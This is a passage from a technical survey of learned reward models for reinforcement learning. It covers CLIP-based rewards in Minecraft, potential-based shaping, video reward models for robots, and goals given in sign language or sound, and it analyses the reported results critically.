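The next table gives success rates in per cent. The MineCLIP agents also received a bonus from the simulator when they succeeded at these tasks, so MineCLIP's contribution is most fairly measured by the difference between its column and the bonus-only column.

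| Task | MineCLIP and bonus | Hand-written reward | Bonus alone | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
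| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original CLIP did not help here, and on the spider task it did worse than no guidance. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because Minecraft's blocky animals look too unlike real ones. MineCLIP averaged 37.2% and the hand-written reward 44.6%, with most of the shortfall coming from the tasks involving sheep. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written reward because a statistical test found no significant difference, but with eight tasks and results that varied widely between runs, the test could easily have missed a real one.

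Four more tasks, such as digging a hole and laying a carpet, had no programmed check for success. MineCLIP's score was the entire reward for these tasks and was also used to label episodes as successes or failures, which gave success rates between 33% and 98%. These labels matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 episodes per task. But an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score could learn to do so without completing the task, in ways that don't appear in those 200 episodes, so these success rates are weaker evidence than the ones in the table.

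Fine-tuning also kept CLIP's large vocabulary. Fan and colleagues gave a trained agent a new command, "hunt a pig", and at first it succeeded 1.3% of the time. After practice with MineCLIP's reward, it succeeded 46% of the time. The reward model needed no new pairs for this, whereas adding a sixth command to Dif-VAR probably would. Other groups have since trained reward models on video of robots in a similar way.

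### Reward-Zero and the first frame

MineCLIP's reward was flawed for tasks involving objects that don't move. An agent told to find a portal could keep receiving reward by looking at one from a distance. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the agent for the change in probability from one step to the next, so it received nothing for standing still.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, also measure progress, but start from the original CLIP and the first frame of the episode. Their score for a state is

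$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\cos(s, g) - 0.3\,\cos(s, s_0)$$

where s₀ is the embedding of the first frame. The second term, the baseline penalty, lowers the score of any picture that still looks like the start. It does the job of Rocamonde and colleagues' baseline sentence, except that nobody has to write one.

The penalty can easily outweigh the goal. As a made-up example, suppose the similarity to the goal rises from 0.25 to 0.27 while the similarity to the first frame falls from 1 to 0.9. The score rises by 0.044, of which 0.030 comes from the picture looking different and only 0.014 from the goal. Knocking a cube off the table also makes the picture look different, so it could raise the score too.

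Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 24 images from six successful runs of simulated robot tasks. Each run supplied four images, taken at the start, one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one image to the next, or 72%. The best alternatives used a vision-language model to describe each image in words and a text encoder to compare the description with the goal. Their scores rose in 12 of the 18 steps. One extra step in 18 is almost no evidence of which method is more accurate, but the score was much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per image against 2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues give no result for CLIP without the penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty helped.

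CLIP did best on large changes, such as a drawer opening. It had trouble with a peg going into a hole, because the peg was about seven pixels wide in its input image.

For the reinforcement learning tests, Zhang and colleagues added their reward to the detailed hand-written one that the robot simulator ManiSkill provides. The baseline was the same algorithm with the hand-written reward alone. They report faster learning and higher success, mostly as learning curves for a four-legged robot walking to a target. These experiments only test the method as a supplement to a hand-written reward, although the "zero" in its name stands for the absence of one. They also computed the extra reward only every 25 steps by default, although the method's speed was supposed to make a reward at every step practical.

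### Why rewards for progress cancel out

It may seem that a good enough measure of progress could replace the task reward altogether. For one common way of paying for progress, a short calculation shows that it can't. Let Φ be any score for states, which the literature calls a potential, and pay the agent

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

at each step. This is potential-based shaping, the form that Goyal and colleagues used for their hints in Montezuma's Revenge. The discounted sum over T steps is

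$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle terms cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) as long as Φ is bounded. The agent can't change its starting state, so it earns the same total whatever it does.

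Suppose a closed drawer scores 0.2, a half-open one 0.5 and an open one 0.9, and γ is 0.9. An agent that opens the drawer in two moves earns 0.25 and then 0.31. It then loses 0.09 at every later step, because 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. Its discounted total is −0.2. An agent that leaves the drawer closed loses 0.02 per step, so its discounted total is also −0.2.

The same calculation explains why this kind of extra reward is safe to add to a real task reward. Adding it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced some well-known failures to extra rewards of other forms. In one case, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward for progress repeatedly. Ng and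 colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from one that rescales the original.

Potential-based shaping can change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with Φ as its first estimate of how good each state is. A good first estimate greatly reduces the exploration needed, but the rewards must still come from another source.

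Yet in Minecraft, payments for changes in probability did teach agents to find portals with no other reward. The explanation is a missing γ. Fan and colleagues paid the plain difference, which we can split in two:

$$P_{t+1} - P_t = \big(\gamma P_{t+1} - P_t\big) + (1-\gamma)\,P_{t+1}$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping and cancels out over a long enough run. The rest rewards the agent for the probability itself, multiplied by 0.01 at their γ of 0.99. Over an unlimited horizon, the plain difference therefore favours the same behaviour as rewarding P directly, including staring at the portal if that gives the highest P. The plain difference helps because it gives the agent clearer feedback. Real episodes end, however, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) in the sum and gives the agent a reason to finish in a high-scoring state.

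Reward-Zero doesn't have the guarantee either. Its full formula is

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\sigma(\Phi)\,\big(1 + \max(0, \Delta\Phi)\big)$$

where r_base is either Φ or the plain change in Φ, ΔΦ is that change, β is a weight, and σ is a smooth switch that turns on as Φ passes 0.7. The bonus goes to the agent at every step at which the scene looks finished, so a scene that only looks finished could hold it there, even though the hand-written reward underneath is correct.

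The bonus may rarely turn on. For Φ to reach 0.7, a picture would need a similarity of 1 to the goal sentence and 0 to the first frame, and real pictures don't come close to that. At a score of 0.2, the switch is less than 1% on. Zhang and colleagues may have chosen the threshold for their caption method, which compares text with text, or rescaled the scores without reporting it.

### Comparing two pictures instead of scoring one

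*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the similarity score with comparisons between pairs of images. A program takes two images from the agent's experience and asks Gemini-2.0-Flash, a general vision-language model from late 2024, which one better achieves the goal. Two small networks learn from the answers and then supply the reward, so the agent doesn't have to wait for Gemini at every step.

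One network gives each image an absolute score r. It learns by making the formula

$$\Pr(i \text{ better than } j) = \frac{\exp r(s_i)}{\exp r(s_i) + \exp r(s_j)}$$

agree with Gemini's answers. The other network takes two images and estimates directly which is better. It compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and pays 1 for progress, −1 for a setback, and 0 if it is unsure or changes its answer when the images swap places. The agent receives the average of the absolute and relative rewards.

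Chen and colleagues built a small test, RingWorld, where the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop. The absolute reward failed because, by the cancellation argument, differences between fixed scores add up to zero over a closed loop. The relative reward succeeded because a network that compares pairs can rate every step as an improvement. This lets the relative reward define a task on its own, but it also means an agent can collect reward by going in circles when that isn't the goal.

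The methods differed on seven of the ten tasks compared, and the table gives their success rates on those seven in per cent. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, also learns from a model's comparisons but uses only an absolute score.

| Task | CLIP similarity | MineCLIP | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry water without spilling | 0 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 67 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
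| Open a drawer | 33 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fight a spider | 59 | 11 | 53 | 85 | 99 |
| Milk a cow | 37 | 31 | 50 | 95 | 38 |
| Shear a sheep | 40 | 20 | 47 | 70 | 67 |
| Hunt a cow | 2 | 9 | 29 | 52 | 58 |

On the robot tasks, RL-VLM-F, which also asks for comparisons, did just as well, so the gain over CLIP came from asking for comparisons. The relative reward made a difference only in Minecraft. The Minecraft figures are rough, because each is an average over three training runs with five test episodes each, taken at the best point in training.

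The older methods were also at a disadvantage in this comparison. The CLIP baseline used a mid-sized model without regularization, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues had trained an agent to kneel only with the largest model. The MineCLIP baseline left out a step in which Fan and colleagues' agents repeatedly imitated their own best episodes. Chen and colleagues made these choices to treat all the methods alike, and they warn against comparing their baseline results with the original ones.

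Testing the models directly on pairs of images measures their judgement independently of how the agents trained. With 100 pairs per task and the wording used in training, Gemini chose correctly between 58% and 91% of the time. It scored lowest on carrying water, but the agent still learned that task perfectly, presumably because the errors weren't systematic and the networks averaged them out. CLIP scored between 47% and 67% on nine of the tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

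On the tenth task, opening a drawer, CLIP was right only 7% of the time, so it consistently scored the wrong picture higher. Yet opening a drawer was among the best cases for Reward-Zero, which uses a smaller CLIP model and almost the same goal sentence. The different scenes and cameras may be enough to explain this. The baseline penalty could also explain it. As the drawer opens, the scene looks less like the first frame, so Reward-Zero's score can rise even if CLIP can't recognize an open drawer.

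## Reward models trained on video of robots succeeding and failing

A photograph of a half-open drawer looks the same whether the robot is opening the drawer or closing it. CLIP scores each image on its own, so even a perfect version couldn't tell opening from closing. Since 2024, several groups have trained reward models that take the instruction and a video of the attempt as input. The training data is mostly recordings of robots rather than captioned pictures from the internet.

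### What a video adds

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, point out that some tasks depend on history, such as those with repeated movements or those described relative to an earlier state. With an ordinary command like "move the cup to the left", a picture of the cup on the table doesn't show where it started, and with "shake the bottle three times", the picture after the third shake may match the one before the first. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, included such cases in a benchmark where robots repeat actions and return to scenes that look alike at different points in the task.

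With video, the reward R(s, g) becomes R(o₁:ₜ, g), where o₁:ₜ is the sequence of images from the start of the attempt to step t. The policy may then have less information than the reward model. For example, if the policy takes only the current image and the command is "press the button twice", its input may be the same before and after the first press, although the reward has changed.

Designers also choose how much video a reward model uses. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that a longer stretch of video gives stronger evidence but is harder to use while the robot is still working. A model can reward the robot at every step if it takes the video so far, but only at the end if it needs the finished video.

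### Grades, progress scores and preferences

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes a finished video and the instruction and outputs a grade from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means the final scene meets every requirement.

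The reward model in *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives feedback during a robot's attempt. It takes the video so far and outputs progress as a number from 0 to 1. If the robot lifts a cup and then drops it, the number should rise and then fall.

The model in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) outputs progress and the probability of success at every frame of a single video. It can also take two videos with one instruction and output a preference, the probability that the first attempt did better.

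*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) sorts 114 methods into five families. Three of them (outcome, absolute progress and relative judgement) correspond to the outputs above. Robometer belongs to a fourth, the hybrids. The fifth, temporal value, covers predictions such as the number of seconds left. These are closer to a value function than to a reward because they depend on how the robot acts. From the same scene, a robot working at half speed needs twice as long to finish.

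Lee and colleagues chose to have their reward model grade progress after comparing three kinds of output on three simulated tasks. They trained one model to output success or failure, one to output continuous progress and one to output one of five progress grades, then used each as the reward for a robot policy. Both progress models worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, but the success-or-failure model worked much worse, possibly because the agent loses the whole reward when that model wrongly outputs failure, while a grade that is off by one still roughly reflects how well the agent did.

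### Labels from the order of the frames

Successful demonstrations provide progress labels without any manual labelling. If a demonstration has T frames and the robot finishes at the last one, frame t gets the label t/T, so frame 5 of 20 gets 0.25. ReWiND trains on these labels, and also pairs each instruction with a video of some other task, for which every frame gets the label 0:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t}, g) - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, g)^2$$

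Video-Language Critic uses the order of the frames but not their exact timing. It takes 12 frames from a video v and a caption c, and outputs a score S at each frame. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{match}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\; S(v^i_{1:t}, c^i) - S(v^i_{1:t+1}, c^i)\big)$$

where L_match is CLIP's loss with N videos in place of N images, and α is a weight. The second term penalises every drop in the score during a successful video. If the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the only penalty is for the drop of 0.1. A score that stays flat and jumps at the last frame has no penalty at all, though it would give an agent no guidance along the way. ReWiND's labels rule out the flat score, but they assume that progress is even in time.

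Both methods assume that later frames show more progress, which is only roughly true even of successful demonstrations. A person operating the robot may pause, or let go of an object to get a better grip, while the label keeps rising. The labels also depend on how long the demonstration lasts. If two people reach the same grasp at frame 10, but one demonstration lasts 20 frames and the other 40, the labels are 0.5 and 0.25. The prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.375, which matches neither label. Robometer predicts a distribution over ten levels of progress, so it can represent both possibilities, but it still averages them when it outputs a number. Liang and colleagues also found that some operators kept recording after the task was done, so they inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

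A network can also learn to score frames by their position in the video instead of by what the robot does. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues marked the first frame for ReWiND's network but did not number the others. They compared this with numbering every frame, using simulated tasks that the model had not trained on. They measured whether scores rose over time in successful videos, and whether the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. Both tests used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. Numbering every frame raised the correlation on successful videos from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered it on ranking attempts from 0.82 to 0.71.

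Progress models are often tested by how well their scores agree with time in the video. A model whose score rises with every frame, whatever the video shows, would do perfectly on this test. Liu and colleagues show an example of a model whose score keeps rising while a video plays backwards.

### Making failures out of successes

Most robot recordings show successes. The largest public source is Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. These recordings leave out most of what a learning agent does, just as the maze pairs included no hallways. Researchers therefore have to collect recordings of failures or create them.

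The easiest way to produce an example of failure is to pair a video with the wrong instruction, as in the hinge loss for mazes and handshapes. But randomly chosen instructions are often too easy to reject. Alakuijala and colleagues found that a model could partly solve the matching task by checking whether the objects in the caption were in the scene, ignoring what the robot did. Standard retrieval scores were therefore a poor measure of whether the model could follow a task, so the team chose between versions of their model using 19 test cases. Each had several videos that began from the same scene but showed the robot grasping different objects.

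Lee and colleagues generated harder mismatches between videos and instructions for RoboReward. A vision-language model describes a successful video in detail, and a language model then writes other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For a robot putting a pepper into a pot, "clean the pot on the stove" gets a score of 1, while an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf gets partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. Finally, a vision-language model checks the instructions and discards those whose grades don't fit the rubric.

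The video can also be altered. Zhang and colleagues play part of a demonstration backwards, which gave ReWiND its name. For example, the program might cut a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup after frame 6 and add frames 5, 4 and 3, so the robot seems to reach for the cup and then lose it. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Without these rewound videos, the rank correlation for ordering attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

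RoboReward's training data includes clipped videos, which stop before the robot has finished and so get a lower grade. Lee and colleagues measured how much each kind of artificial failure contributed to their smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error was 0.845 grades with all the data, 1.075 without clipped videos, and 1.450 with neither clipped videos nor rewritten instructions. The last version was still trained on real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot tests graded by people, but these all came from one type of robot.

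Artificial failures differ from real ones in ways that may matter. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that an object being dropped does not look like a grasp played in reverse. Neither rewinding nor clipping imitates the complete, smooth video of a robot putting the right object in the wrong place.

Video-Language Critic used simulated failures, made by replacing 70% of a demonstrator's actions with random ones. Alakuijala and colleagues then trained agents on six simulated tasks that were not in the reward model's training data, and measured success after as much practice as an agent needs to solve the task with a hand-written reward. Agents given both the learned reward and a true reward for finishing succeeded 72% of the time, against 41% with the true reward alone. Replacing Video-Language Critic with LOReL, an earlier learned reward, gave 59%, though the margin between the two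 is uncertain because the standard errors were around ten points. When the reward model was trained on 698,000 recordings of real robots instead of simulated ones, adding it to the true reward raised success only from 58% to 63% across 25 tasks.

### Learning from comparisons between attempts

Real failures are hard to label with progress. If a robot picks up a marker, drops it, picks it up again and runs out of time, t/T is clearly wrong, and a person would have to grade each frame. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Robometer trains on such comparisons, so it can use failures that have no progress labels.

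Liang and colleagues assembled more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people, and built pairs from them in three ways:

- Two attempts at the same instruction, one of which went better.
- Two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for one of them.
- A demonstration and a version of it with part of the video reversed.

Each video supplies eight frames, whatever its length, so that the model can't use length as a clue. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, processes the instruction and both videos. The training loss is the sum of three losses, for the preference, the progress and the success at each frame. A failure without a progress label contributes only to the preference loss.

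To see what the comparisons added, Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer without some of its parts and tested them on new recordings from three institutions. The table shows Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of attempts that a model ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's τ) |
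|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means that about 66% of the pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation with time hardly changes, so a test on successful videos alone would not have shown the improvement. RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.50 on the same ranking test. Robometer's lead comes partly from having more data, but a version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data still reached 0.55.

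### What the grades on RoboRewardBench mean

Lee and colleagues also built a test, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot. Each video has a grade from 1 to 5 that people checked. They asked 22 vision-language models to grade the same videos and measured each model's mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its grades and the correct ones.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena videos |
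|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, last of the 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

An error of 0.665 means that the model is off by two thirds of a grade on average. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The average doesn't show how the errors are distributed, which matters to an agent learning from the grades. The model might be one grade off on two videos out of three and right on the rest, which would still give the agent useful guidance. Or it might be right on five videos out of six and give a 5 to a complete failure on the sixth,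 which would be dangerous.

RoboReward 8B's lead over GPT-5 mini is small, about one grade in every 38 videos. The lead is larger on the RoboArena videos, which contain natural failures. These videos make up over a third of the test, but the published numbers imply that they count for only about a twentieth of the overall figure, because it averages over data sources. RoboReward also has an advantage because it was trained on data from the same sources as the test, although the test tasks were new to it.

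No model did well on every robot. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one set of videos from Austin to 1.366 on videos of a PR2 robot in Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on a set from Berkeley (0.395, compared with 1.174 for GPT-5), but its error on a set from KAIST in South Korea was 1.491. Even RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot. A laboratory therefore can't tell from a good average whether a model will work with its own robot and camera.

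The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025. Liang and colleagues' survey tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it used different videos and measures, so the results can't be placed on the 1-to-5 scale. GPT-6.1 Sol's final scores identified the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. The much smaller RoboReward and Robometer were about as good as GPT-6.1 Sol at filtering. For each of the three models, the top-scoring tenth of attempts had about twice the share of full successes found among all attempts.

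### Training real robots

All three newer reward models have been used to train policies on physical robots. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after practice, with the result of a different reward for comparison.

| Reward model | Task | Before | After | With another reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Average of five tasks with two arms | 12 | 68 | 10 (Video-Language Critic) |
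| RoboReward 8B | Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5 | 50 | 75 (a person) |
| RoboReward 8B | Open a drawer | 10 | 80 | 90 (a person) |
| Robometer | One-stage task | 20 | 85 | 55 (RoboReward 4B) |
| Robometer | Two-stage task | 20 | 70 | 20 (RoboReward 4B) |

ReWiND's robot practised for about an hour, or 50,000 steps, on tasks such as folding a towel and opening a bin in a cluttered scene. A person still had to put the objects back and signal success. Zhang and colleagues could not replace that signal with a threshold on the progress score, because the range of scores varied between new tasks.

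The signal also ends the attempt and adds a bonus reward. ReWiND rewards the robot at each step for how much progress it has made so far, so the bonus has to exceed what the robot could collect by hovering near the goal, like the Minecraft agent staring at a portal.

The comparison with Video-Language Critic is not entirely fair. In the simulated tests, for which the details are available, Zhang and colleagues trained it on successful demonstrations only, without the failures its creators had used. Its rewards tracked elapsed time almost as well as those of a ReWiND model trained on the same demonstrations (0.64 against 0.67), but its rank correlation on attempts of different quality was −0.18, against 0.76 for the ReWiND model.

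Lee and colleagues gave their robot arm a reward only at the end of each attempt, and let it practise for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. They ran 20 trials for each result, so the gap between RoboReward and a person on the drawer task is two trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, raised success to only 10% on the monkey task and 45% on the drawer task, which fits its higher error on the benchmark. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it.

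That correlation may not hold across measures of accuracy. RoboReward 8B is well ahead of the 4B version on RoboRewardBench, but slightly behind it on Robometer's ranking test, with a τ of 0.47 against 0.50. Liang and colleagues therefore used the 4B version as their comparison on a real robot. The 4B version often gave the top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. Robometer's separate output for success made fewer such errors. That output determined when an attempt was over and when to move on to the second stage, so people only had to reset the scene. The one-stage task took at most 45 minutes of practice.

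In all these experiments, the robot began with a policy that already succeeded some of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that this initial ability strongly predicted how well the robot would learn a new task. ReWiND did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong thing, partly because the training method kept the new policy close to the old one.

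## Adding sign language or sound by way of a modality the system already knows

RoboReward, ReWiND and Robometer all take the goal as a written instruction, so they can't directly take a goal given in sign language. Training a separate reward model for each kind of goal, as Edwards and colleagues did, requires new pairs of goals and states every time. It usually takes less work to convert the new kind of goal into something an existing system accepts. That can be text, an embedding that the agent already uses as a goal, or a series of target states in the agent's model of the world.

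### Transcribing the goal into text

A program T turns a signed or spoken command x into text, so the reward is R(s, T(x)) and the reward model R stays unchanged. Training T requires recordings labelled with words, but no pictures of the agent's environment. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses the same idea for goals given as video, images, language or a mixture. One AI agent turns the goal into a task definition with completion criteria, and another reads the definition and controls the robot.

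Two papers from University College London, both called *SignVLA* and largely by the same people, turn signing into text for a robot. The February paper, *SignVLA* by Tan, Bai and colleagues (2026), handles finger-spelling, in which the user spells each word letter by letter:

1. MediaPipe, a hand-tracking program, locates points on the hand in each video frame, and the system rescales them relative to the wrist and the size of the hand.
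2. A classifier predicts a letter for each frame.
3. The system keeps the latest predictions in a sliding window and accepts a letter once it has been the most common one there for a set number of frames.
4. A "space" gesture ends the word, and the system replaces the letters with the nearest word in a small dictionary.

The nearest word is the one with the smallest edit distance, which is the number of letters to insert, delete or replace. For example, APLE is one insertion away from APPLE. But if the user spells BOX and the classifier mistakes the X for a W, the result is BOW, which is one edit away from both BOX and BOWL. The formula has no cut-off for words that are too far away, so it also replaces a word missing from the dictionary with one that is in it. If the dictionary has CUP but not CAP, a request for a cap becomes a request for a cup.

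The finished command, such as "GRAB APPLE", goes to GR00T N1, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia. The robot succeeded 86.5% of the time with typed text, 79.3% with finger-spelling and 84.7% with smoothed finger-spelling. Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't give the number of trials. Even with 200 trials for each figure, the 1.8-point gap between text and smoothed finger-spelling could easily be chance. Their tables of recognition accuracy use a Chinese Sign Language dataset, so they don't show how well the system reads finger-spelled letters.

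The June paper, *SignVLA* by Bai, Tan and colleagues (2026), recognises 33 whole signs, such as PICK, BUTTER and BASKET. An LSTM processes the hand positions over time, and an attention layer gives more weight to the most informative frames. The system accepts a sign when it is the top prediction for three frames in a row and at least eight frames have passed since the last accepted sign. A template then turns the accepted signs into a sentence such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket".

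Bai and colleagues report 88.9% accuracy on 288 test recordings, although their counts for each sign add up to 248 correct, or 86.1%. With a vocabulary of 200 everyday words, accuracy was only 67.0%.

The GR00T policy then succeeded in 94.5–98.5% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. These trials used the sentence for an already confirmed sign, so the success rates apparently leave out recognition errors. The counts for individual signs give a rough idea of how much those errors could matter. The system recognised 11 of 11 recordings of PICK, 14 of 17 of MILK, 9 of 10 of PUT and 16 of 18 of BASKET. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the system would recognise all four signs in a sequence about 66% of the time. Tests on a physical robot are still to come.

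Neither system learns a reward. GR00T is a policy trained on demonstrations, and the experimenters measured the success rates but did not train the robot on them. To reward a robot for fulfilling a signed command, someone would have to pass the text to a reward model such as Robometer, which neither paper does.

### A confident reward for the wrong object

Passing the text on would also pass on the mistakes. The June system recognised only 2 of 6 recordings of BOTTLE and 3 of 6 of BOX, and it tended to confuse these signs with each other and with BOWL, because the handshapes look alike. Suppose a user signs "pick up the bottle", the system outputs "pick up the bowl", and a good reward model scores the robot's camera image against the text. The scores here are invented:

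| Image | Score for "pick up the bottle" | Score for "pick up the bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot holding the bottle | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Robot holding the bowl | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the classifier mistakes another sign for BOWL, the reward model receives only the sentence about the bowl, so the robot earns 0.95 for picking up the bowl and 0.05 for picking up the object the signer meant. The high score doesn't reveal the mistake, because it measures how well the image fits the text, not how well the text fits the sign. More practice only makes the robot better at fetching the bowl. Smoothing doesn't help if the classifier predicts BOWL in every frame, since it removes only errors that last a few frames.

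One remedy is to keep the recogniser's doubts instead of just its top answer. Suppose it gives BOWL a probability of 0.5, BOTTLE 0.4 and BOX 0.1. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives

$$R(\text{bowl}) = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

$$R(\text{bottle}) = 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.41$$

The robot would still choose the bowl. But the reward could be at most 0.50, compared with about 0.95 for a clear command, so the program could ask the user to repeat the sign before practice begins. This works only if the recogniser's probabilities match how often it is right.

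### What finger-spelling and single signs leave out

Finger-spelling represents the words of a written language, so a person who finger-spells a command to a robot is spelling it out in English. Tan and colleagues chose it for its speed and reliability, but like the handshapes in the 2017 maze, it leaves out most of what signed languages express through movement, space and the face. The June system takes whole signs and their movement as input, but its features come only from the hands, so a change in the signer's face can't affect the command.

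The June system also converts each sign to a gloss, a written label such as BOWL. Tan and colleagues warn that glosses lose grammatical detail and information about space. This loss is serious for a robot because a signer can show where one object should go relative to another by where they place their hands, and a string of glosses keeps only the order of the labels.

Systems that translate continuous signing into sentences could keep more of this, but a fluent translation can still be wrong. *RVLF* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese sentence that means "There is no medicine for regret in the world." An earlier system translated it as a sentence about cheating without regret. That translation still scored about 70 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a robot would get the right command.

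Three searches of one preprint archive found no reward model trained directly on signed goals since the handshape experiment of 2017, though the searches didn't cover the rest of the web and such a model may exist. The closest results use reinforcement learning for other purposes. *RVLF* rewards a translation system for producing better text. *Signs of Language* (2022) teaches a simulated hand to finger-spell, and *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2024) teaches a simulated humanoid to imitate five signs. *SignBot* (2025) comes closest to a conversation. It translates a person's signing into text, generates a reply and converts the reply into signs, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to follow the poses. The last three reward accurate signing, not doing what a signer asked.

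### Mapping a sound to a goal the agent already uses

Some goals are hard to transcribe because they aren't language. In *STEVE-Audio* (Lenzen, Raut and Melnik, 2024), the goal is a sound from Minecraft, such as the noise of someone digging dirt. The agent, STEVE-1, already followed goals given as MineCLIP video embeddings. For text goals, it used a prior, a small network that turns a sentence's embedding into a plausible video embedding. Lenzen and colleagues built another prior for sound and left the policy unchanged.

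The first step was to train a model to match sounds with video. The model combines MineCLIP's video encoder with an existing audio encoder trained to classify sounds. Both encoders stay fixed while the networks on top of them are trained with CLIP's method of matching true pairs within a batch. The resulting sound embeddings lie in a new space that STEVE-1's policy has never used, so the prior has to map each one to a video embedding in MineCLIP's original space. The prior samples from possible embeddings rather than producing a single fixed one, which makes sense because the same digging noise can go with many different scenes.

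This method needs recordings that pair the new modality with one the agent already uses. These are easy to get for sound, since gameplay videos come with audio and need no labels. Lenzen and colleagues used 25 hours of YouTube videos without commentary, plus about two hours of gameplay chosen to suit the test tasks. The agent did poorly without those two hours. The method would be harder to apply to sign language, because videos don't come with a signed description of what is happening.

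In the tests, each agent had two minutes to collect as much of an item as it could, with ten runs per task. The table shows the amount collected with a sound as the goal, as a multiple of the amount collected with text or video.

| Item | Compared with text | Compared with video |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Dirt | 8 | 7.25 |
| Seeds | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Sand | 17.7 | 5.1 |
| Leaves | 2.9 | 1.6 |
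| Cobblestone | 0.7 | 0.7 |

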